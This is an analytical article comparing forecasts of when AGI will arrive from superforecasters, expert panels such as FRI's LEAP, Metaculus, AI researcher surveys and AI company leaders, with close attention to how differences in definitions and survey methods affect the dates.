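The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They forecast alone, then in teams, and wrote down their reasons. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the answers, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023)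 reported these medians.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| "Advanced AI", 50% year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Number answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

A straight line between the superforecasters' 2050 and 2100 probabilities on the Bostrom question reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years after their date for "advanced AI". The gap is probably mainly because "advanced AI" was easier to achieve. It required a single system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A system could do all that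 and still be unable to run a business or a laboratory. Bostrom could require more, and forecasters had to guess his standard as well as the pace of the technology. The questions also differed in format, since the Bostrom question asked for probabilities by fixed years and the "advanced AI" question asked for dates.

Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together. The standard deviation of their answers fell by 38% on the date of advanced AI and by 42% on the Bostrom question, while the AI experts' answers spread further apart. Five to nine AI experts answered, so one or two people could have caused the wider spread. It is also unclear how much the superforecasters learned from one another, since one participant later recalled hardly any arguing in their subgroup.

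### How far these panels stood from Samotsvety

The best comparison for Good Judgment's AGI forecast is the one Samotsvety published in September 2022, because the definitions appear to match and the deadlines are close. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within about 20 years, and Good Judgment's panel gave 12%. The lowest forecast among Samotsvety's eleven forecasters was 10%, close to the typical forecast on Good Judgment's panel. The gap is more striking because Good Judgment's panel had eight more months of AI progress to consider.

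Samotsvety and Good Judgment were closer on whether AGI would arrive by 2100, with forecasts of 73% and 60%. Most of their disagreement was about timing. If AGI does arrive by 2100, Samotsvety's forecasts imply a 44% chance that it comes within the first 20 years, while Good Judgment's imply 20%.

The XPT's superforecasters were even further from Samotsvety, which in January 2023 gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, defining AGI as AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test. The XPT's 1% forecast for the same year is a poor comparison because it was about whether Nick Bostrom would be persuaded that AGI existed. Its forecast for "advanced AI" is a closer comparison because the definition also included an adversarial Turing test. The superforecasters typically gave advanced AI a 5% chance by 2035.

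Their extra requirements explain some of that gap. The Metaculus question requires robotic skills, the XPT's criteria did not, and Samotsvety used only the Turing test. 80,000 Hours nevertheless lists all three forecasts as using the same definition, and on that basis gives the year by which there is a 25% chance of AGI as 2047 for the XPT and about 2029 for Samotsvety. The different definitions account for part of this 18-year difference, though it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

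Panels of superforecasters also disagreed with one another. After the tournament, 78 of the XPT's superforecasters answered a survey that used almost exactly the Future Fund's definition of AGI. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, compared with 40% from Good Judgment's panel. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and involved no discussion, and Hadshar found signs that people had answered it carelessly. About 26% of the superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Their median probability of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though the later deadline includes the earlier period.

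Good Judgment's 40% deserves more weight than the survey's 13% because its panel had studied a long argument about advanced AI and could revise its answers after debate. But the two groups may have shared members, and neither represents superforecasters in general. Samotsvety doesn't either, although some of its members were superforecasters. The team's strong interest in AI may have affected the dates it forecast more than its members' superforecaster status did.

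## When does the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AGI?

In spring 2026, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The panel's AI experts also gave 80%, and their date was 2050. Both dates are medians that assume the panel reaches this agreement before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a 50% chance of agreement by roughly 2057.

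FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and planned to survey it about once a month for at least three years. Each survey has five or six questions. Because it is a standing panel, FRI can ask the same people the same question again, which Samotsvety did not do.

### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. In computer science, they chose highly cited authors from several age groups and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists had written widely cited work on AI and technology, belonged to a panel of prominent US economists, or had attended conferences on the economics of AI. For industry, FRI looked for people who had contributed to leading models or worked at heavily funded AI companies, and for policy, it invited research staff at think tanks and similar institutions.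 Invitees could recommend others.

By November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 from policy, 76 from computer science, 76 from industry and 68 from economics. FRI's lists for the four fields included about 4,000 people, and 280 of them (7%) had completed a survey.

Low participation can skew the results if the people who took part think differently about AI from those who didn't. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of top AI labs were underrepresented, making up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. When FRI gave less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones, its main results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in the traits FRI measured had little effect, but reweighting can't rule out that, within each group, the people who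 found AI most important were also the most willing to join.

Superforecasters were far easier to recruit. FRI invited 67 through Good Judgment Inc., and 60 took part. FRI does not weight their answers. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies. FRI weights the public's answers to match the US population.

Not every LEAP panelist answers every survey. *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, and the superforecasters dropped out less than the other two groups.

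### How panelists state a forecast

Panelists give a probability for a yes-or-no event, and usually give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their forecast for a quantity or a date. One early question was about the share of US work hours in 2030 in which people would use generative AI. The experts' median answers for the three percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. A panelist whose 25th percentile is 9% thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be 9% or less.

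These three-part answers let FRI measure how unsure each person is as well as how much people disagree. It fits a curve to each person's answers, mixes the curves into one, and splits the spread of the mixture into two parts:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2035 with a standard deviation of 6 years, and another expects it in 2055 with a standard deviation of 14. Their variances are 36 and 196, which average 116. The means each lie 10 years from their midpoint, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 216, and disagreement between the experts accounts for 46% of it.

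Across LEAP's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total uncertainty in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%. A typical expert's own range is therefore much narrower than the full range of expert opinion, which affects how to read the AGI dates below.

Panelists also explain their answers in writing. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters put in the most work, spending a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts, although FRI paid them half as much ($83 a survey against $167). Nearly half of superforecasters' explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with a quarter of experts'.

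FRI offers prizes for accuracy on top of these payments. A prize can encourage careful thinking about a question that settles in 2027, but it probably does little to encourage it for a question that could stay open until the end of the century.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The first survey, in the summer of 2025, had no question about when AGI would arrive. The closest question was about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. All three describe AI's abilities, whether or not anyone uses them. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as professionals doing the same work and costs no more than they do.

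| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI handles about half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | AI handles almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Quick but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
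| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for major prizes |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same chores in any US home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing too |
| Experts' average answer | 28% | 49% | 23% |

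The 49% comes from subtracting the two figures FRI highlighted from 100%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average of 14%, below the experts' 23% and the public's 26%. That left 86% for slow and moderate progress combined. Moderate progress was the most popular choice in all three groups, so the superforecasters' average for slow progress must have been below 43%.

Individual answers varied widely. The middle half of superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 5% to 19% chance, and the middle half of experts gave it a 10% to 30% chance.

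The rapid scenario is harder to reach than most definitions of AGI because it includes robots. One expert wrote that it "essentially describes AGI" and gave 2030 as their median date. Another expected rapid progress in almost every area except robotics, where the moderate scenario seemed closer. Someone who thought AI would soon match people at all office work, but not at plumbing, could reasonably have favoured the moderate scenario. A low probability for the rapid scenario therefore does not measure how likely the panel thought purely cognitive AGI was by 2030.

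### Was slow progress really slow?

After FRI published the results in November 2025, critics objected that even the slow scenario described very capable AI. A panelist who expected AI to stall had no scenario to choose that fit this view. The label "slow" may also have encouraged people to treat working household robots and AI that completes half of all eight-hour programming jobs as the least that could happen by 2030. One critic noted that the Metaculus community, which tends to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable general-purpose household robot until 2032.

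One FRI researcher replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower and "rapid" anything faster. Some panelists had even thought AI already met the description of slow progress. The reply addresses the missing option but not the influence of the labels, and FRI did not report a version of the question with different labels.

The critics' objection has lost much of its force for software, though their point about robots is a stronger one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate would take a skilled person. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* records METR's finding in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours. A model that good can plausibly complete about half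 of eight-hour tasks, which is roughly what the slow scenario required by the end of 2030. The match isn't exact, because METR's tasks are neater than many freelance jobs.

### A predicted vote, reported as a probability

The more serious objection was about what the percentages meant. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match to AI progress. It then reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, though it had not asked how likely each scenario was.

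A predicted share of votes and a probability can be very different. A forecaster might be almost certain that a candidate will win an election with 55% of the vote, so 55% is a poor estimate of the candidate's chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist could be sure that AI progress will be moderate and still expect 15% of the panel to call it rapid.

Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, they expect a share *a* of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, they expect a share *b* to choose "rapid" anyway. Their best prediction of the vote is

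*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

and so the probability behind the prediction is

*p* = (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

If 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened and 10% would wrongly report it if it didn't, the superforecasters' average of 14% corresponds to a 5% probability of rapid progress. If 90% would still recognise it but nobody would wrongly report it, the same 14% corresponds to about 16%. The experts' 23% becomes 16% on the first assumption and 26% on the second. FRI did not ask the panelists what they assumed about their colleagues.

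The formula also assumes that panelists answered the question as written, and some clearly didn't. One superforecaster later said he had given his own probability instead. The scenario descriptions took up several pages, so panelists could easily have forgotten the exact wording by the end. The published averages probably mix predicted votes and personal probabilities in unknown proportions.

FRI accepted this criticism within a few weeks and changed its report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. FRI's researchers maintained that the error had little effect on the report's main conclusions, which draw on many other questions. That seems fair for the report as a whole, but this question came closest to a forecast of AGI and attracted attention for that reason. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average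 Expert Disagrees* presented the 23% figure as the odds experts gave to tech leaders' timeline.

The question was awkward, but asking about the panel's vote lets FRI score the forecasts even though people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It also separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from their estimate of what everyone else will conclude. FRI could have had both benefits by asking each person for their own probability and then for their forecast of the vote.

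### What counted as AGI in 2026

FRI asked about AGI directly in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
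- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition demanding. An AI that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would not qualify if it fell short as a therapist or a diplomat. The definition is more lenient in other respects, since it doesn't require robots and an AI could fail at one task in ten in each occupation and still qualify. The AI could also cost $300 an hour where a professional costs $60. At that price few employers would replace anyone, so AGI in this sense could exist for some time without changing the economy much. The Future Fund's definition, by contrast, was about economic transformation.

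A footnote in FRI's summary gives a different definition, under which a commercial AI has to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations, and the footnote has no cost limit. Panelists more likely used the two-part definition, since FRI presents it alongside the results and it contains exact thresholds. The footnote seems to be a loose paraphrase, so anyone quoting the 2047 or 2050 date should give the two-part definition.

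Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this, assuming it happens. Because FRI asked for a probability this time, the confusion over the three scenarios should not recur. But the forecast is about a vote, not about when such a system would appear, and the vote may lag behind the technology. No one can test an AI against top professionals in every office job, so panelists would have to judge from partial evidence, and the more cautious half might take years to agree. The 80% also excludes any future in which AGI exists but most of the panel never accepts it.

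The vote is hypothetical for most of the period because FRI has committed to running the panel for only a few years. In practice, respondents were estimating when a group of well-informed people would be convinced.

### From 2050 to 2057

Assuming agreement comes before 2100, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these percentages by the 80% chance that agreement comes before 2100 gives overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

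| By | Chance, if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance of AGI passes 50% between 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts the crossing in 2057. The curve probably flattens over that period, since the yearly chance is lower after 2065 than before, which would put the crossing about a year earlier.

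The superforecasters' figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The year when their unconditional probability reaches 50% is harder to estimate because FRI's summary does not include the superforecasters' quartiles. If their probabilities rose after the median at the same rate as the experts', that year would be about 2054.

These conversions are approximate, partly because they combine medians that may come from different people. For example, three panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, 50% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does arrive before 2100, at 80%, 50% and 30%, respectively. Multiplying the group medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances for 2050 are 64%, 25% and 28.5%, so the true median is 28.5%. The error is probably smaller for the real panel, because people who doubt that AGI will come at all are likely to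 give late dates too. Measuring it would require the individual answers.

The experts' quartiles also appear to describe a typical expert's uncertainty, without the disagreement between experts. That would follow FRI's usual method, which takes the medians of everyone's 25th and 75th percentiles. If disagreement about AGI accounts for half of the variation, as it does on LEAP's questions overall, the whole group's forecast has twice the variance of a typical member's, and about 1.4 times the standard deviation. The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 would then widen to about 37 years. A curve that averaged all the experts' beliefs would therefore probably put the chance of AGI by 2039 above the 20% in the table. That difference matters more to someone preparing for early AGI than whether the median is 2055 or 2057.

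### Why coding skill comes so much earlier

In the first three waves, superforecasters mostly agreed with experts, and where they differed, they usually expected less progress. In Wave 8, they forecast AGI three years earlier than the experts did. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, but the superforecasters also expected faster progress on software.

FRI asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on METR software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters expected AI to reach this level about 19 years before most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming it ever does, and experts expected a gap of 20 years.

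The definition of AGI explains some of this gap, since programming is only one occupation and the date depends on the last occupation AI masters. Programming is also a field in which people can often check an AI's work automatically. Even so, two decades is a long time for AI to spread from programming to other office jobs. A panelist who holds both forecasts must expect serious obstacles outside software or think it quite possible that progress will slow.

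In Wave 8, FRI asked its panel which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040 and when the rapid scenario would arrive, but its published highlights don't report the answers. The experts' explanations in Wave 1, which were about progress by 2030, do show which obstacles they had in mind.

Robotics was the obstacle that the experts agreed on most. It hardly matters for the Wave 8 definition, which leaves out physical work, so it may be one reason why someone could doubt the rapid scenario and still expect AGI fairly early. Reliability is more relevant, because AI would have to do complicated work from start to finish without mistakes to outperform strong professionals, and several experts doubted that it could. Others expected a shortage of energy, computing power or good training data. Any of these could slow the development of better models, and expensive energy or computing could also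 keep a capable system above the cost limit. Some thought today's language models would never reach AGI without a fundamentally new approach.

Experts who expected faster progress pointed to years of steady improvement as developers used more data and computing power, and to the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete. They thought competition between companies and between countries would attract enough money for whatever computing power and energy AI needed. Many also said that AI could help improve AI, which could shorten every later step. This is probably the most important disagreement for the AGI date, because if AI's skill at programming speeds up AI research itself, a gap of 19 years between the two milestones looks much too long.

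Another argument concerned bottlenecks in the wider economy. As AI speeds up some kinds of work, whatever it can't speed up would increasingly hold back the rest. One expert compared these bottlenecks to the Suez and Panama canals, where a blockage does more damage the more shipping there is. This is a good reason to expect slow economic change but a weaker reason to expect AGI late, because FRI's definition requires only that the system be on sale. Bottlenecks could still delay the panel's agreement that AGI has arrived if panelists wait to see AI's effects in the economy first.

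### The surveys after Wave 8

FRI's summaries of the next two surveys contain no new AGI date. They report what panelists expect to happen if the slow or the rapid scenario for 2030 occurs. This avoids the problem of the predicted vote, because panelists no longer have to guess which scenario others will choose.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress over the next few years is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

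The experts expected a smaller effect on economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past two decades. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert expects growth of 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more.

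Growth of 5% would be a historic acceleration for rich countries, but far below the explosive growth that some forecasters associate with transformative AI. The rapid scenario is in most ways more demanding than Wave 8's definition of AGI, since it includes physical work and allows AI to cost no more than a human professional. Many of the experts therefore seem to think that AI could outperform nearly every office worker and leave the economy growing at a rate that several developing countries have already achieved, so their 2050 date for AGI should not be read as a forecast of an economic transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

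## How do superforecasters' dates compare with those of Metaculus, AI researchers and lab leaders?

In 2022, superforecasters with no special interest in AI mostly expected AGI later than people who worked on it. Samotsvety, whose members were especially interested in AI, gave a date close to the Metaculus community's. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, expected AGI in 2047, slightly earlier than the panel's experts, who expected it in 2050. Both dates were far later than those of the Metaculus community, which expected AGI in 2030, and leaders of AI companies, who predicted it within a few years. Different definitions of AGI could explain much of the gap with the company leaders, but probably less than half of the gap with Metaculus.

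### The forecasts of 2022 and 2023

Metaculus has two long-running AGI questions. The weaker one requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the maths section of the SAT and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stronger one requires a tougher, adversarial Turing test, broad expert knowledge, programming skill and the ability to direct a robot that assembles a model car.

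AI researchers' dates come from AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reported the answers of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The surveys covered two milestones: "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation.

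| Group | Date of forecast | Definition | 50% year | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | "Advanced AI": one system passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and a video game | 2060 | No |
| XPT AI experts | June–October 2022 | Same | 2046 | No |
| Good Judgment's panel | May 2023 | AI transforms the economy | About 2085 | No |
| Samotsvety | September 2022 | AI transforms the economy | 2060s | No |
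| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes an adversarial Turing test | 2041 | No |
| Metaculus, weaker question | October 2022 | One system passes four tests | 2028 | No |
| Metaculus, stronger question | October 2022 | Four harder tests, including robotics | 2040 | No |
| AI researchers | June–August 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 | On no major disruption to science |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Same | 2047 | Same |
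| AI researchers | June–August 2022 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2164 | No |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Same | 2116 | No |

The dates for Good Judgment and for Samotsvety's first forecast are interpolations, since neither group gave a year by which AGI was 50% likely. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in 2068. Assuming instead that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it has not already arrived, gives a date of about 2062.

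The researchers answered under a milder condition than the one LEAP later used. They had to assume that science would continue without a major negative disruption, such as a global catastrophe, but they could still express doubt that AI would ever reach the milestone.

The two XPT rows make the cleanest comparison in the table because both groups answered the same question in the same months, so none of the 14-year gap between them comes from different definitions. The comparison's weakness is that only nine AI experts gave a date.

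The much larger group of researchers in the 2022 survey gave 2060 as the year when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, including surgery and house wiring. The XPT's superforecasters gave the same year for "advanced AI", a far easier milestone that only requires passing the XPT's four tests. Someone who expects the harder milestone in 2060 should expect the easier one sooner, so the researchers were probably more optimistic about AI progress than the superforecasters.

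That conclusion depends on which of the researchers' answers you believe. The gap between their dates for tasks and for occupations was more than a century in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. Grace and her co-authors could not explain it. They noted that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume no disruption. The people who forecast occupations had also just considered four specific jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them how hard some work is for machines.

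Two other answers the researchers gave in 2023 are just as hard to reconcile. They gave a 25% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by the early 2030s, but 80,000 Hours points out that their median chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%.

Question format also affects the dates. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each given probability put the 50% mark for high-level machine intelligence in 2040, while those who gave a probability for each given year put it in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. This 17-year difference comes from format alone and is larger than the gap between the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts. Both XPT groups used the same format, so the comparison between them is unaffected, but a gap of 10 or 15 years between separate surveys is hard to interpret.

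The dates also depend on how individual forecasts are combined. Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both involve judgement calls. Grace's team averaged whole probability curves, while FRI usually reports the median of its panelists' answers. Among Samotsvety's eight forecasts, the mean 50% year was three years later than the median.

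### Was Samotsvety really close to Metaculus?

Samotsvety's 2041 and Metaculus's 2040 are only a year apart, but the forecasts used different definitions and were made at different times. Samotsvety's January definition required only the adversarial Turing test, while the Metaculus definition also depended on robotics. Samotsvety's members answered two months after ChatGPT came out, while the Metaculus figure dates from the month before its release. Both differences should have led a group with the same views as the Metaculus community to give a date earlier than 2040. The two forecasts also aren't fully independent, since Samotsvety adapted its definition from a Metaculus question whose community forecast was public.

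Even so, the two were much closer to each other than either was to the XPT's superforecasters. The XPT's date was 20 years later than Metaculus's, even though its definition was easier to meet in one important respect, because it did not require a robot. Correcting for the definitions would therefore probably widen the 20-year gap.

On the economic definition, Samotsvety's forecast looks less like Metaculus's. Its implied date in September 2022 was in the 2060s, at least 20 years after Metaculus's date for the stronger question and roughly 20 years before the Good Judgment panel's date on what seems to be the same definition. Samotsvety's dates were consistently earlier than those of other superforecasters, but it expected AGI around 2040 only under some definitions.

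Epoch AI, which had asked for Samotsvety's January forecast, rated it the best of the judgment-based forecasts in its review of AI timelines. Among models based on the details of AI development, Epoch rated Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" highest. That model estimates the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain. Its median was 2052, about a decade after Samotsvety's. The ratings reflect how convincing Epoch's team found each approach, so they are not evidence of accuracy.

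### The forecasts of 2026

Lab leaders rarely give a year by which they think AGI is 50% likely, and their best-known statements often contain no date. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI safety, quotes two of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2025, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that people were rapidly running out of convincing reasons why AGI would not arrive within the next few years. Neither statement includes a probability, and Altman's could be true even if AGI takes a long time to build.

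In January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that leaders at the top labs were among those who expected it within one to four years, which also means 2027 to 2030. The leaders' predicted dates therefore seem not to have changed over that year.

| Group | Date of forecast | Definition | 50% year | Conditional? |
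|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals in every office occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2047 | On agreement before 2100 (about 2054 without this) |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Same | 2050 | Same (about 2057 without this) |
| Metaculus, weaker question | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | September 2027 | No |
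| Metaculus, stronger question | July 2026 | Four harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 | No |
| Lab leaders | January 2025 | Unclear | 2027–2030, not stated as a 50% year | Not stated |
| Lab leaders | Early 2026 | Varies | 2027–2030, not stated as a 50% year | Not stated |

Samotsvety isn't in this table because it has published no AGI date as a group since January 2023. AI researchers are missing too, but their latest survey points to an earlier date. AI Impacts surveyed them again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2047 date from 2023 therefore seems outdated as a summary of what researchers believe.

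The Metaculus date for the stronger question changes quickly. In February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than it had been a year before, according to 80,000 Hours. By July it was November 2030. The gap between LEAP and Metaculus could therefore be a couple of years larger or smaller depending on the month, but it would still be large.

### Superforecasters and experts on the same panel

LEAP's superforecasters and experts answered the same question in the same weeks, so differences in definition can't explain the three-year gap between their dates. That gap is too small to mean much, but the earlier gap was 14 years and ran in the opposite direction.

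Some of that change may come from who counted as an expert. The XPT's date of 2046 came from AI specialists, while LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers. The AI specialists on LEAP's panel may well expect AGI before 2050. If so, superforecasters could still expect AGI later than the people who build AI do, even though they now expect it earlier than the panel as a whole.

The AI Impacts surveys give some support to this idea. In 2023, AI researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, including physical work. Nearly three years later, after much progress in AI, LEAP's experts gave 2050 for a milestone that excludes physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts therefore look more cautious than the researchers. However, LEAP's date also depends on most of the panel being convinced, and the two organisations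 combined their answers differently.

AI researchers also disagree among themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies in August and September 2025. Most agreed that AI would gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the researchers at the leading labs. An expert median therefore depends partly on how many of the experts work at those labs, and few of LEAP's experts do.

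### How much of the gap with Metaculus comes from definitions?

The unconditional date from LEAP's superforecasters is about 2054, roughly 23 years later than the date from Metaculus's stronger question, which is also unconditional. The superforecasters' conditional date is 16 years later than the Metaculus date.

The two groups' forecasts barely overlap. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for the stronger question runs from March 2028 to October 2036. LEAP's experts gave only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming the panel would agree at some point this century.

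The Metaculus and LEAP definitions are each stricter than the other in some respects. Metaculus requires robotic skill and LEAP does not, which should make the Metaculus date later. But 80,000 Hours points out that an AI could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of the tests involves long projects or original scientific insight. LEAP requires AI to beat strong professionals in every office occupation, and most of the panel must accept that it has.

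Metaculus users have also forecast how long superintelligence will take to follow the weaker form of AGI. Their median is 28 months, which would put superintelligence at about January 2030 if weak AGI arrives in September 2027. A superintelligent AI should be able to outperform professionals in every office job, so the Metaculus community seems to expect an AI that meets LEAP's standard of ability by the early 2030s.

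This estimate is rough because medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for the weaker AGI question. The forecast was also wide, with its middle half running from 8 months to almost 10 years.

Even if such a system took another ten years to become cheap enough and to convince most of LEAP's panel, the Metaculus date on LEAP's terms would be 2040, still 14 years before the superforecasters' unconditional date. With that generous allowance, differences in definition would account for about 9 years of the 23-year gap. Most of the gap looks like a real disagreement about how soon AI will be able to do all office work.

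Forecasts that use the same definition can also differ a lot depending on who makes them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteers who made predictions about AI during 2025. About three-quarters of them reported professional or academic experience in the field. Half of the volunteers expected high-level machine intelligence, as AI Impacts defines it, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Some of the 17-year difference arises because the volunteers answered later and had seen more progress, but much of it probably comes from who chose to take part.

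Self-selection could also affect the researcher survey, which had a 15% response rate in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Grace's team checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That check can't show whether people who found the subject exciting were more likely to answer.

### The gap with lab leaders

Definitions could explain more of the gap between LEAP and the lab leaders, because the leaders' definitions are looser. OpenAI's founding charter describes AGI in terms of "most" economically valuable work, and Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition. That is a much lower bar than LEAP's "every" office occupation, since the last few occupations could take many years. Other leaders avoid the term AGI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) mainly uses "powerful AI" instead.

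LEAP's superforecasters are much closer to the lab leaders on software. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, their median year for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more is 2028, which is within the leaders' range. A leader who thinks of AGI mainly as AI that can do a software engineer's work might disagree with them very little about the next few years. If the leader means AI that can replace nearly any office worker by 2030, they disagree by about two decades, and differences in definition can't explain the gap.

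### Fast AI progress and fast growth

Forecasts of economic growth are a poor substitute for AGI dates because they combine a view about AI with a view about the economy. FRI separated the two in its March 2026 study, *Forecasting the economic effects of AI*. The participants were economists, specialists from AI companies and think tanks, members of the public, and 38 people with highly accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated how likely rapid AI progress was, and forecast the economy both overall and assuming rapid progress. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) cites the study alongside FRI's paper on LEAP.

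FRI illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% in 2030 if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Their overall expectations are

0.4 × 8% + 0.6 × 2% = 4.4%

0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2.4% = 2.8%

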